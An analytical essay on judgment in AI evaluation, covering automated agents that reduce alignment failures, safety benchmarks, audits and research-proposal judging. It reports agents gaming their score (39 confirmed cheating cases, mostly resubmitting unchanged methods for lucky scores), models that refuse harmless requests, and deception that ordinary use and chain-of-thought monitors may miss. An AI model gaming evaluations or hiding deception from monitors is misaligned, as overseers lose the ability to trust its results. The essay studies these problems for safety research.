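On deception, the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on which human score one uses. Anthropic reports that the agents' final results closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. But it also says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Whether that means a ratio or percentage points, the best human proposal must have closed more than 60% of the gap. It used the same central idea as the agents' method, which was to train the model to give its own honest answers even under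 pressure.

The agents are good at improving a fixed score, and they cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting from a human idea made little difference to their results, although human directions had helped in the April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. Nobody has tested how the researchers would have done with 150 attempts.

### A score that rewards even improvement

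For each benchmark b, the study calculates the *closed fraction*, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

This is the same calculation as PGR, with the untrained model's score as the baseline and a perfect score of 1 as the ceiling. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these k fractions, which is the kth root of their product.

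Suppose a method closes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks. Its arithmetic mean is 0.60, but its geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.42. Another method that closes 0.5 of the gap on each benchmark scores 0.50 either way, so it ranks below the first method by arithmetic mean and above it by geometric mean. The geometric mean also gives researchers more reason to improve the weakest result. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the score from 0.42 to 0.52, while raising the 0.9 to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.43. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the score is zero.

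This preference makes sense if the benchmarks measure the same failure in different settings, since a real fix should help in all of them. It makes less sense if they measure separate behaviors, because a method that fixes two but not the third would score zero.

Using a geometric mean noticeably lowered the overall score for sycophancy. The best method closed 67.7% of the gap on a benchmark about feedback and 33.3% on one about flattering a user's self-image, but its overall score across three benchmarks was 26.4%, which implies about 8% on the third. The arithmetic mean would have been about 36%.

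Chen and colleagues changed the scoring rule when they had agents reduce ten failures at once in two larger models. Those models already did well on most of the ten, so a single failure with no improvement could easily have reduced the whole score to zero. As *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* explains, the new score is the geometric mean of the gap closed on the failures that improved, multiplied by the share of failures that improved. A method that closes 40% of the gap on five failures and none of it on the other five scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 under the new rule and zero under the old one.

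### Choosing the failures, benchmarks and models

The team chose failures that researchers had studied widely and that a deployed model might plausibly show. It then narrowed each one to a specific behavior. Deception, for example, covers lying under pressure but not lying on instruction, which the team considers a different mechanism. The team could include only failures that had a benchmark, which rules out new and very rare ones. Anthropic also notes that the study did not measure political bias.

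Before admitting a benchmark, the team inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. The labels had to be correct, the responses had to show the intended behavior rather than a misunderstanding of the task, and the benchmark had to differ from the others in the set. It also had to run in about 30 minutes. This inspection will reveal a badly broken benchmark but can easily miss a moderate flaw. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 25 examples has a 28% chance of containing no wrong labels.

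Some benchmarks compare an answer with a fixed key, and others have a language model grade free text. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, comes with its own grading model. When a benchmark's grading model was too slow, the team replaced it with another after checking that the replacement reproduced the original grades. A benchmark graded by a model is an automated judgment check, even if the agents see only a number.

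The team also picked small models with plenty of room to improve. For each failure, it took the model with the most room among those that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark for that failure. This is reasonable for a study of how to fix failures, but the results give little evidence about models that already behave fairly well. Because the team used different models for different failures, the range from 26% to 96% does not show which failures are hardest to fix.

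### A capability gate that allowed large drops

A model could avoid many failures by becoming useless, so the researchers added a capability gate. The team tested every trained model on 300 questions from MMLU (academic knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following precise instructions). They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three benchmarks was entirely below the untrained model's.

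All ten reported methods passed this gate, and all ten made the model worse at following instructions. The methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination lowered its IFEval score by 9.5 to 12.0 percentage points. The methods did less harm to knowledge, with MMLU scores steady or higher for eight of the ten. Mathematics scores were steady or higher for seven, but fell by 10 points for the reward hacking method.

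An invented example shows how a 12-point drop can pass. Suppose a model follows the instructions in 140 of 200 prompts before training (70%) and in 116 afterwards (58%). The intervals are approximately

70% ± 6.4, or 63.6% to 76.4%, and 58% ± 6.8, or 51.2% to 64.8%.

They overlap slightly, so the method passes. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant. The standard error of the difference is

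√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200) = 0.048,

so the drop is 2.5 standard errors, which an ordinary test would call significant at the 5% level. Chen and colleagues calculate that a drop has to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before the gate rejects a method.

The ten results together are stronger evidence than any one of them. If training had no real effect on instruction following and the results were independent, the chance that all ten would fall is about one in 1,000. The ten runs used only five models and the same 200 prompts, so the results are not fully independent, but noise is still an unlikely explanation.

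The gate also gave the agents no reason to limit the damage. A method with a slightly higher safety score ranked above another even if it lost ten points on IFEval and the other lost none.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged", and one version of their abstract says the methods "largely" preserve capability. But Anthropic's summary says the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which the IFEval results contradict.

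A stricter gate could require evidence that the drop is smaller than, say, five points. With 200 prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about nine points, so even a method with no measured drop would fail. Bringing that margin below five points would take around 700 prompts when comparing two separate percentages. That might be too slow for every attempt, but the team could have done it for the ten final methods.

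In the experiments on larger models, another gate more than halved the best score. It rejected models that refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model did, based on a judge model's refusal ratings from 1 to 10. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.02, but the gate rejected it because its average refusal rating was 1.87 and the limit was about 1.02. The best accepted method scored 21.61 and did worse on nine of the ten failures.

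Even an average as low as 1.87 on a ten-point scale could mean that the model received the worst rating in nearly 10% of conversations and the best in all the others. The benchmark scores cannot settle whether the safety gain is worth that many needless refusals, because that depends on what the model is for.

### What the safeguards test

The study has several safeguards against methods that merely raise a score. Each one changes some of the team's choices and keeps others.

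| Safeguard | What it changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Several benchmarks per failure | Questions, framing and some graders | The definition of the failure |
| Secret benchmark | Questions, and sometimes the task format | The definition, since it must test the same mechanism |
| Petri audit | Format, scenarios and grader | The definition, and grading by a language model |
| Larger models | The model | The definition, tests and graders |

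The case for using several benchmarks is strong. In one experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents tried to reduce prompt injection using only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Three similar experiments on jailbreaks produced almost no average improvement on benchmarks the agents had not been optimizing.

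Some of the secret benchmarks are stronger tests than others. The prompt injection benchmark requires the model to use tools, which makes it quite different from the tasks the agents worked on. The privacy benchmark is part of a larger one whose scores the agents were already trying to improve, so a method could do well on it by teaching the model the larger benchmark's definition of privacy.

Petri is the most demanding of these tests, and the gains on it were uneven. Over three-turn conversations, the reported method for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the best possible score of 1. For deception, the score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the best method in that run had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. Smaller gains are to be expected on Petri because it is designed to find the worst moment in a hostile conversation, but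 a model that scores 5.7 still deceives people.

Beyond some point, better benchmark scores also stopped predicting better audit results. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 under Petri, about the same as the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, and they offer several explanations, including that small models may have little room left to improve. In a separate run on sycophancy, the agents could only use methods that a judge model rated as novel. The winner of that run beat the ordinary run's winner on the benchmarks but did worse under Petri, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model.

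Petri's results also depend on the auditor instructions and the rubric for each failure, both of which its team wrote. One model acted as both auditor and judge. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives. That study had three models judge every conversation, which at least makes disagreement between judges visible.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The team rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognize a test, but Petri was now the target, so this result is weaker evidence about behavior elsewhere than the earlier audits were.

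Finally, the team used a language model to check the agents' work for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, none of which became a reported result. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic notes that the monitor works partly because the agents still write down what they are trying to do, which future models may not do.

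### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

All of these safeguards assume that the benchmarks measure roughly what their names suggest. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was an early challenge to that assumption. It examined whether safety benchmarks simply reward more capable models. The study combined a dozen capability benchmarks into one score and calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it across up to 26 chat models. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A company could therefore raise these scores by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety.

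This objection applies only weakly to the August study. Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after training, and general knowledge hardly changed. Several of their benchmarks also come from families in which scores did not rise with capability in 2024. The correlation with capability was −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, which the August study uses for power seeking, −66.8% for a test of sycophancy, and between −28% and −43% for jailbreak attacks on HarmBench. But Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, because the benchmark may measure something that is neither capability nor safety.

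More recent studies have found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks of refusal or bias often ranked the models quite differently from other benchmarks of the same property. Two benchmarks' shared use of a language model as judge predicted similar rankings better than a shared label did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement may be legitimate, since a concept like bias has many sides.

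Several benchmarks and Petri improved together in the August study, possibly because their judges share judging habits. The jailbreak experiments are evidence against this explanation. Language models grade the jailbreak benchmarks too, yet raising the score on one did not reliably raise the scores on the others.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the prompts from that of the grading. They had 13 models answer the prompts of five benchmarks, including two that the August study uses for jailbreaks, and graded every answer by all five grading methods. Changing the grading method affected the results more than changing the prompts did for eight of the 13 models. In the most extreme case, 97% of a set of answers counted as unsafe under one grading method and 12% under another.

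A strict grader lowers scores both before and after training, so comparing a model with itself cancels out part of this effect. What the grader penalizes still matters, because some graders mark a refusal as unsafe if it also explains the dangerous topic, while others penalize only usable instructions. Agents working with the first type could raise the score by making refusals shorter, which might not make anyone safer.

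Agreement also varied by subject. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the rank correlation between benchmarks averaged 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. The August study uses other privacy benchmarks, which may agree better. But if they don't, improvement on a secret test taken from one of them is weak evidence that a model protects privacy better in general.

Even a single benchmark can mix several properties. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analyzed the HarmBench results of 81 models and found that a single tendency to refuse could not explain them well. Results on requests to reproduce copyrighted text followed a different pattern from the rest, probably because they depend on what a model has memorized as well as on whether it refuses. The data come from a public leaderboard that grades responses differently from HarmBench's developers,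 so the pattern might not hold in the August study.

Sycophancy is about how a model treats people, but *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) observes that researchers define it in different ways and mostly measure it without involving people. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that each benchmark fixes the number of turns, the wording of the pushback and whether the user names an answer, though any of these might affect the result. Chen and colleagues could test their reported method more directly by having people compare the model's answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

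## What the cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, people's decisions changed the result substantially, even where a computer did the scoring. The cases differ in who made those decisions, whether outsiders can see them, and how a mistake would be discovered.

| Case | Choices left to people | Who made them | Can outsiders inspect them? | Measured effect of a different choice | What could expose a bad choice |
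|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tests | Which tasks to include and what the hidden tests require | The original projects' developers, OpenAI and Scale AI | Yes, for public tasks | GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2% after OpenAI dropped tasks its reviewers considered unfair | Someone reads a correct patch that failed |
| Maintainers' review | What makes a patch fit to merge | METR's four maintainers and FrontierCode's task authors | Not for FrontierCode, whose tasks are private | Models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with tests | A merged patch causes bugs or extra work |
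| Arena | Which votes, opponents, entries and style features count | Arena's staff and the companies that enter models | The rules are public, but the scores of private entries are not | Style control moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th | People use the released model and find it worse than its rank |
| Machine-checked proofs | What the formal statement says | Whoever writes it in Lean | Yes, with enough expertise | The short proof of Erdős problem 124 fails without the zeroth powers | A suspiciously easy proof or a false consequence |
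| Faster training | The baseline's settings, the scale and the metric | Usually the new method's inventors | Yes in published papers, but not for OpenAI's test text | Tuning one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast | A larger training run brings no saving |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Models, reference answers and permitted methods | Anthropic's researchers and Nvidia's annotators | Yes, for the preference labels | The best method had a PGR of 0.97 on chat and 0.47 on code | A trial on a production model, where people can judge its work |
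| Ten alignment failures | Definitions, benchmarks, graders and pass marks | Chen and colleagues and the benchmarks' developers | Yes, for public benchmarks | A limit on needless refusals cut the best accepted score from 48 to 22 | A deployed model does harm and somebody notices |

The effects are in different units, but five can be written as ratios. For coding tests, maintainers' review, faster training and the two alignment cases, one choice changed the result by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2. These are among the largest effects anyone measured, so most choices probably matter less. GPT-4o's score also rose partly because the remaining tasks were easier. Still, someone who reports a 10% improvement should check that it holds under a few other reasonable choices.

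The people who made the choices had different interests. The developers who wrote the tests in SWE-bench wanted to confirm their own fixes and gained nothing from a model's score. The inventors of an optimizer gain if AdamW looks slow, although people with no stake in the result could also have made the shuffling error that weakened Sophia's baseline. In weak-to-strong supervision, the researchers who set the test also decided which of the agents' methods were hacks.

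What outsiders could check depended on their access. At least three teams could audit SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests are public. Singh and colleagues could detect Meta's 27 private variants on Arena but could not publish the scores Meta had seen. A maintainer who would disagree with a FrontierCode blocker will probably never learn that it exists.

### Definitions and statistics in 445 benchmarks

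The seven cases were chosen because judgment matters in them, so they can't show how common the problem is. *Measuring what Matters*, the review led by Andrew Bean at Oxford, covers a broader sample. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. From those, 29 experts chose the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark, then answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

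About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring. The reviewers considered 52% of those definitions widely accepted and the other 48% contested. So only about 41% of all the articles (0.782 × 0.522) had a definition that the reviewers considered widely accepted.

The scoring was much more mechanical than the definitions. About 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score, while 17% used a language model as judge. Since 59% had a contested definition or none, at least

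0.81 + 0.59 − 1 = 0.40

of all benchmarks combined exact matching with a construct that had no agreed definition. They resemble Team A and Team B in the invented example of method X, who could count replies accurately and still disagree about honesty.

Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose two models score 70% and 73% on 300 questions. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the three-point lead could easily be due to chance. Readers of the other 84% would have to work this out for themselves.

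A statistical test would not correct a poor choice of questions. In about 12% of the benchmarks, all the items came from data that happened to be available. The review gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review gives some support to the view that alignment is harder to define, since alignment benchmarks often had contested targets, such as harmlessness. But alignment benchmarks made up only 8% of the sample, while about 37% of the sample had contested definitions. Even if every alignment benchmark had a contested definition, more than three quarters of the contested definitions would come from other subjects.

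These percentages also depend on the reviewers' judgment. Two reviewers independently assessed a random 46 of the articles, with an average kappa of 0.524, which for a yes-or-no question corresponds to agreement in about 76% of cases. The low percentage for statistical tests is probably fairly reliable, because a reader can check an article for one. Whether a definition is "widely agreed" is harder to judge, and another group of experts might have given a noticeably different figure.

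### The same data, different conclusions

People can disagree about a result even when the definition is clear. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same soccer data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds.

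*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites two larger studies of this kind. In one, 73 teams tested a hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In the other, 164 teams tested six hypotheses about financial markets, and the differences between teams were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. If those two sources of error are equal and independent, the true margin of error is about 1.4 (√2) times the one a single team reports.

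*When AI Analysts Disagree* tested whether AI agents agree more than people do by having them repeat a human study. The agents disagreed much as the human teams had. More agreement was plausible because training pushes models toward one best response. The agents analyzed the data independently, received written reviews from other AI agents, and then saw the five top-rated reports. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

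The disagreement remains even after bad analyses are removed. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate, and had an AI auditor filter out faulty work. Among the analyses that the auditor approved, changing the model or the persona in its instructions still shifted the results. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later study of agents' analytical choices, 86% of the reports had passed the audit. About a third of the 1,120 recorded choices did not fit the team's standard list for classifying them, and at least one such choice changed a conclusion, so a checklist of known choices would have missed it.

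Researchers disagree about how easily an agent's instructions bias its conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents instructed to hold opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in fields including public health and political science. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times on a well-known question about immigration and social policy. Instructions to take an anti-immigration view changed the agents' methods but did not shift their overall estimates or verdicts. Twenty runs on one question are not enough to rule out such bias elsewhere. The study found agents more vulnerable to bias at the last step, when they turned estimates into a verdict.

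AI research has produced similar disagreements without anyone planning them. Two careful teams ranked optimizers differently, and six counts of the defective tasks in SWE-Bench Pro ranged from 113 to 480. Unlike people who study old soccer matches, AI researchers can usually run the experiment again with other settings, and agents reduce the work involved. *When AI Analysts Disagree* uses one agent to list the choices behind a paper's result and another to check that each alternative is valid. Applied to a claim that a new training method beats an older one, this would show how many defensible versions of the comparison the new method wins, though deciding which versions are defensible would still be a judgment check.

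### What use and revenue can correct

Even if capabilities research and alignment research both depend on judgment, one may be easier to verify than the other. Carlsmith defends a limited version of the view that they are about equally easy. He thinks much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results. AI companies also have commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate scientific work by AI, which would benefit alignment too. But he makes an exception for alignment research that is closer to philosophy or futurism, and he considers it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate.

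Carlsmith is right to claim only that both kinds of research involve judgment. We can't tell from that how often the judgment is wrong or how soon anyone finds out.

One of his critics argues that capabilities research gets a second check later. Even if its benchmarks are flawed, more capable AI should eventually bring in more revenue and, later still, raise the production of chips and electricity. Developers can also try again if a new model disappoints. For alignment, the critic sees no outside check except human judgment, which may be faulty, and no guarantee that people could recover from a mistake.

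Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument. Seeing how an advanced AI behaves when it could do serious harm would settle whether it is aligned, but nobody can safely create that situation. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the system they care about. In most sciences, later work corrects such judgments. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That delay was tolerable, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone discovers the error.

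Several of the capabilities cases fit this argument. The ranking of Meta's experimental Llama 4 model lost most of its value within days, once people could try the released version. Most developers of large models kept using AdamW despite published claims that other optimizers were twice as fast, and careful comparisons later showed that they had lost little by doing so.

But use does not correct every error. Companies reported scores on SWE-bench Verified for about a year and a half before OpenAI's audit found that at least 16% of its tasks were flawed. Sales figures could not have revealed this, since they don't show which tests reject a correct patch. KataGo beat its ordinary opponents, and its weakness appeared only when researchers searched for it. A flaw that appears only in unusual situations can go unnoticed through a lot of normal use, whether in a Go program or in a chatbot that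 seems aligned.

Deciding whether a model is useful in practice also takes human judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. This is a good reason not to equate a high index score with the ability to do a job. But Epoch had to decide what to expect of an employee, much as METR's maintainers had to decide what to expect of a patch.

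Another weakness of revenue as a check is that it rises with anything customers will pay for, which may include flattery. If a sycophantic model sells better, its revenue will show that it is popular but also make an alignment failure harder to correct.

Some of the alignment cases do have a safe test. Anthropic safely tried one of the agents' weak-to-strong methods on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no clear improvement, so the method's good PGR on small models had not carried over. Users can also notice many cases of sycophancy or invented facts, and the developer can then retrain the model. These failures can still hurt people, but developers normally survive them and can learn from them.

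Deception is different because the more skillful it is, the less evidence of it ordinary use provides. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for failures that are hidden or irreversible. These are only some of the failures that alignment researchers study, but they matter most if AI systems become very powerful.

A few capabilities claims have the same problem. Kaplan wants to base limits partly on tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. If those tests underestimate the model, finding out by deploying it would be dangerous. The two fields differ a lot on average, but for any particular claim it is more useful to ask whether people would notice if it were false and whether they could still put things right.

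### When several safety tests share a blind spot

A developer who can't observe the outcome directly may run many tests to compensate. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this works less well than it seems if the tests tend to fail together. They may do so because research agents share weights and training data, experiments share assumptions, or human reviewers share biases.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. It takes five tests, each of which always passes an aligned model and wrongly passes a misaligned one 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, a misaligned model passes all five tests with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. By Bayes' rule, a model that has passed them all is misaligned with probability

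(0.1 × 0.00032) / (0.1 × 0.00032 + 0.9) = 0.00004.

Now suppose that all five tests use the same judge model, and that a misaligned model has a 10% chance of fooling this judge completely. Each test still makes a mistake 20% of the time overall, but half of those mistakes now happen on all five tests at once. The probability becomes about

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.011.

The risk is about 300 times as high as before, though no single test has become less accurate. To calculate it, someone has to estimate how often the judge fools everyone at once, which the test results alone don't show.

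Existing safety benchmarks overlap. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analyzed 192 models on eight benchmarks and found that three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained most of the differences between the models. Eight good scores may therefore amount to about three separate pieces of evidence. Two tests of truthfulness ought to agree, but their agreement is a problem when it comes from a shared grader, which the results of Desai and colleagues suggest can happen.

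Capability benchmarks can also share blind spots. For example, two might reuse the same faulty questions. Developers who carelessly combine results from such benchmarks will overrate a model, and their customers will probably complain.

### Two repeatable measurements, one false assumption

Another critic of Carlsmith's essay doubts that normal science is as reassuring as he suggests. The critic wanted to know how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Published measurements differed widely, at about one millisecond and about ten.

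Repeating both experiments would not resolve the conflict, because each would give the same answer again. The critic attributes the conflict to one experiment's false assumption that how fast a neurotransmitter clears from the gap between two cells shows how fast the cells reabsorb it. The neurotransmitter can leave the gap before the cells have reabsorbed it. To resolve the conflict, someone has to suspect that a sound measurement is measuring the wrong thing. The critic considers such thinking about construct validity essential even in the most empirical sciences.

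Carlsmith agrees that normal science and many number-go-up tasks need a lot of conceptual thinking, but he classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by the thinking that produces it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, yet physicists could test its predictions. Similarly, once somebody suggests that the gap clears before reabsorption is complete, biologists can probably design an experiment to test the idea.

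If a new optimizer appeared twice as fast as AdamW, its inventors would get the same result however often they repeated the comparison, because they would use the same badly chosen learning rate each time. Once Wen and colleagues questioned that choice, they could test it by tuning the rate. In a similar case from alignment research, one of the agents' methods against prompt injection did well on a single benchmark, but tests on two others showed that it had not solved the problem in general.

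The critic replied that when an AI reviewer says a paper overlooks something, a person can usually look into it, but the person has no such way to check a claim that the paper overlooks nothing.

The cases give strong evidence that competent people can look for errors, think they have finished, and still miss some, although this evidence comes from programming and mathematics. OpenAI paid 93 developers to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench, and a later audit still found 82 flawed tasks among the 500 they kept. Mathematicians reviewed each of their 50 formal statements from the *Annals* by hand, and AI audits later found mistakes in 11 of them.

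Carlsmith answers that this problem affects every field in which people want AI to do research. An AI asked for faster training methods might also overlook the best one, and nobody would know. He is looking for reasons why alignment in particular would be harder, and an AI's silence about a flaw is such a reason only when combined with the argument about feedback. An overlooked flaw in a coding benchmark led to a year and a half of misleading scores, but a flaw in the evidence that a powerful AI is safe might go unnoticed until the AI is in use.

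### How well researchers judge research proposals

The evidence so far shows that human judgment is unavoidable, but not how good that judgment is. Choosing what to study depends especially heavily on judgment, because there is no result yet to look at. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experienced researchers agree when they compare proposals for AI safety research, and tested whether language models can predict their preferences.

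Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in total. One question was what research could help when a model resists known prompt injections in tests but falls for new ones after deployment. The judges were ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. They spent about ten minutes in total on each proposal.

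Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter for confidence raised agreement to 68%. The filter did most of the work.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
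|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgments, agreement with the other pair was slightly lower after discussion than before. It rose only among judgments the researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these made up 65 of the 353 comparisons (18%). Discussion may have helped people recognize when they had good reasons for a view, but with samples this small, part of the increase could be chance.

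The final benchmark keeps only confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other. Its 92 pairs have an estimated human agreement of 77%. A stricter calculation, limited to the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%. These figures show that experienced researchers can agree on clear cases, but they do not measure agreement on proposals of similar quality, which research managers often have to choose between.

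Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreements. In 37% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal or did not know about earlier work, or the text or task was unclear. More time and better instructions could fix many of these. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. An experiment could settle some of those disagreements. But in 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and no experiment can determine what weights they should use. The rest had other causes.

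The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. The other 18 scored close enough to 50% that their results might have been due to chance. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

One reason was that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Claude Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. This looks more like a consistent bias than an inability to judge, and a consistent bias may be easier to correct. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

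The comparison with people is not entirely fair to the models. In the discussion of *TASTE* on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other before giving their final answers and the models could not. One of the study's authors agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader thought ten minutes per proposal was too little time for anyone to form a considered opinion.

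The benchmark is also small, with only 92 pairs. The margin of error on a model's score would be about ten percentage points if the pairs were independent, but many share a proposal, so the true margin is larger and the results can't rank the models reliably. Still, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, which suggests that models that do well on general tests of AI agents don't necessarily have good judgment of this kind.

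Agreement with researchers is a proxy for good judgment. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful findings, so a model would lose points for correctly disagreeing with the researchers. Carrying out even a few pairs of proposals would provide better evidence, although someone would then have to judge which project had been more useful.

The study also can't show that safety proposals are harder to judge than others, because it included none from capabilities research. The author who replied on LessWrong acknowledged that capabilities research has many tasks of this sort too. Giving ten capabilities researchers the same amount of time to judge proposals in their own field would show whether they agree more than 53% of the time. Capabilities proposals would also be easier to follow up, since researchers can measure a promised speedup in a training run.
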